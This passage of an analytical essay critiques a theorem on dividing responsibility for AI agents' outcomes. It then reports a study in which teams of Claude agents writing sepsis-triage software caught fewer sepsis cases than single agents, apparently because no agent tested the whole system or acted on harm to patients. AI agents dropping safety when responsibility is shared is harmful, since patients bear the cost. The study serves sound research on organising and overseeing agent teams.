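Even as a result about dividing responsibility, the theorem depends heavily on the foreseeability requirement. Suppose a driver runs a red light, knowing there is a one in 100 chance of a crash, and hits a parked car. Under that requirement, she could bear no more than 1% of the responsibility, and nobody would bear the other 99%. The case involves no AI and no loop, so the paper's claim that a fair division always exists without a loop looks wrong. The proof of the corresponding result below the threshold assumes that the participants' chances of foreseeing an outcome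 add up to at least 1.

The limit of 1 − L is doubtful too. If an agent approves 95% of claims, someone who knows nothing about its reasoning can predict an approval with 95% confidence, however autonomous the agent is. An earlier step in the paper's appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the final limit does not.

An organisation that keeps all four requirements cannot avoid the theorem by naming one answerable person in advance. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that this assigns all the responsibility by ignoring what the person caused or could foresee. If the head of customer service set the limits and can stop the agents, she does affect the result, but holding her fully responsible would still go beyond what she could have predicted.

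But organisations can reject the foreseeability requirement, as the law often does. The London bus company was liable for its driver's conduct even though it had forbidden that conduct. Organisations can also separate the duty to answer from blame. Britain's rules for senior managers do this by penalising managers only if they fail to take reasonable steps. The head of customer service can explain why she set the limit at £500, and how she checked that it worked, even if she didn't foresee a particular refund.

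Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can rest on the group's combined effect, and they suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions as another way to avoid it. Allowing 10% of responsibility to remain unassigned only raises the threshold for a loop of three to 0.7.

### How a safety lead changed agent teams

Naming someone in advance can change what happens as well as who answers for it afterwards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers.

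One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the instructions, treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500 and a missed case was fatal. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases caught.

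With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams scored about 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, about 35 with Opus 4.6, and about 5 or less with the two weaker models. In the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Good results from a single agent therefore don't show how a team of the same agents will behave.

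The researchers then changed how the teams worked. A *safety lead* was one of the eight programmers, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. A *safety document*, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what the finished system had to achieve. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the ordinary team's safety score, averaged across the five models.

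| Arrangement | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead alone was very effective on the sepsis task but made no clear difference to the news recommendations. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable choice. In another test, with ten consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of teams running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's, and adding a document helped more.

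Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the psychological term for people's tendency to do less when others could act instead. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. After accounting for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. This is good evidence for their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, which was not statistically significant.

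Other ways of assigning responsibility worked less well on the sepsis task and did not reliably close the gap. In one version, the researchers told every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and in another they told the programmers to report concerns to the project manager.

Agents often had a sensible reason to leave a problem alone, because each had a limited task and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also cause harm. The safety lead had explicit permission to cross those task boundaries. The retailer could similarly let one agent test the whole refund process and, if it finds a problem, hold any payment until someone resolves it.

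The study tested only Claude models, and it measured safety, not how easily someone could trace a decision later. But a named lead should also make an investigation easier. If nobody tested the complete system, an investigator can identify which agent was responsible for testing it and check whether that agent received the necessary access. Because the lead is itself an agent, the investigator would also need to know which person gave it the job.
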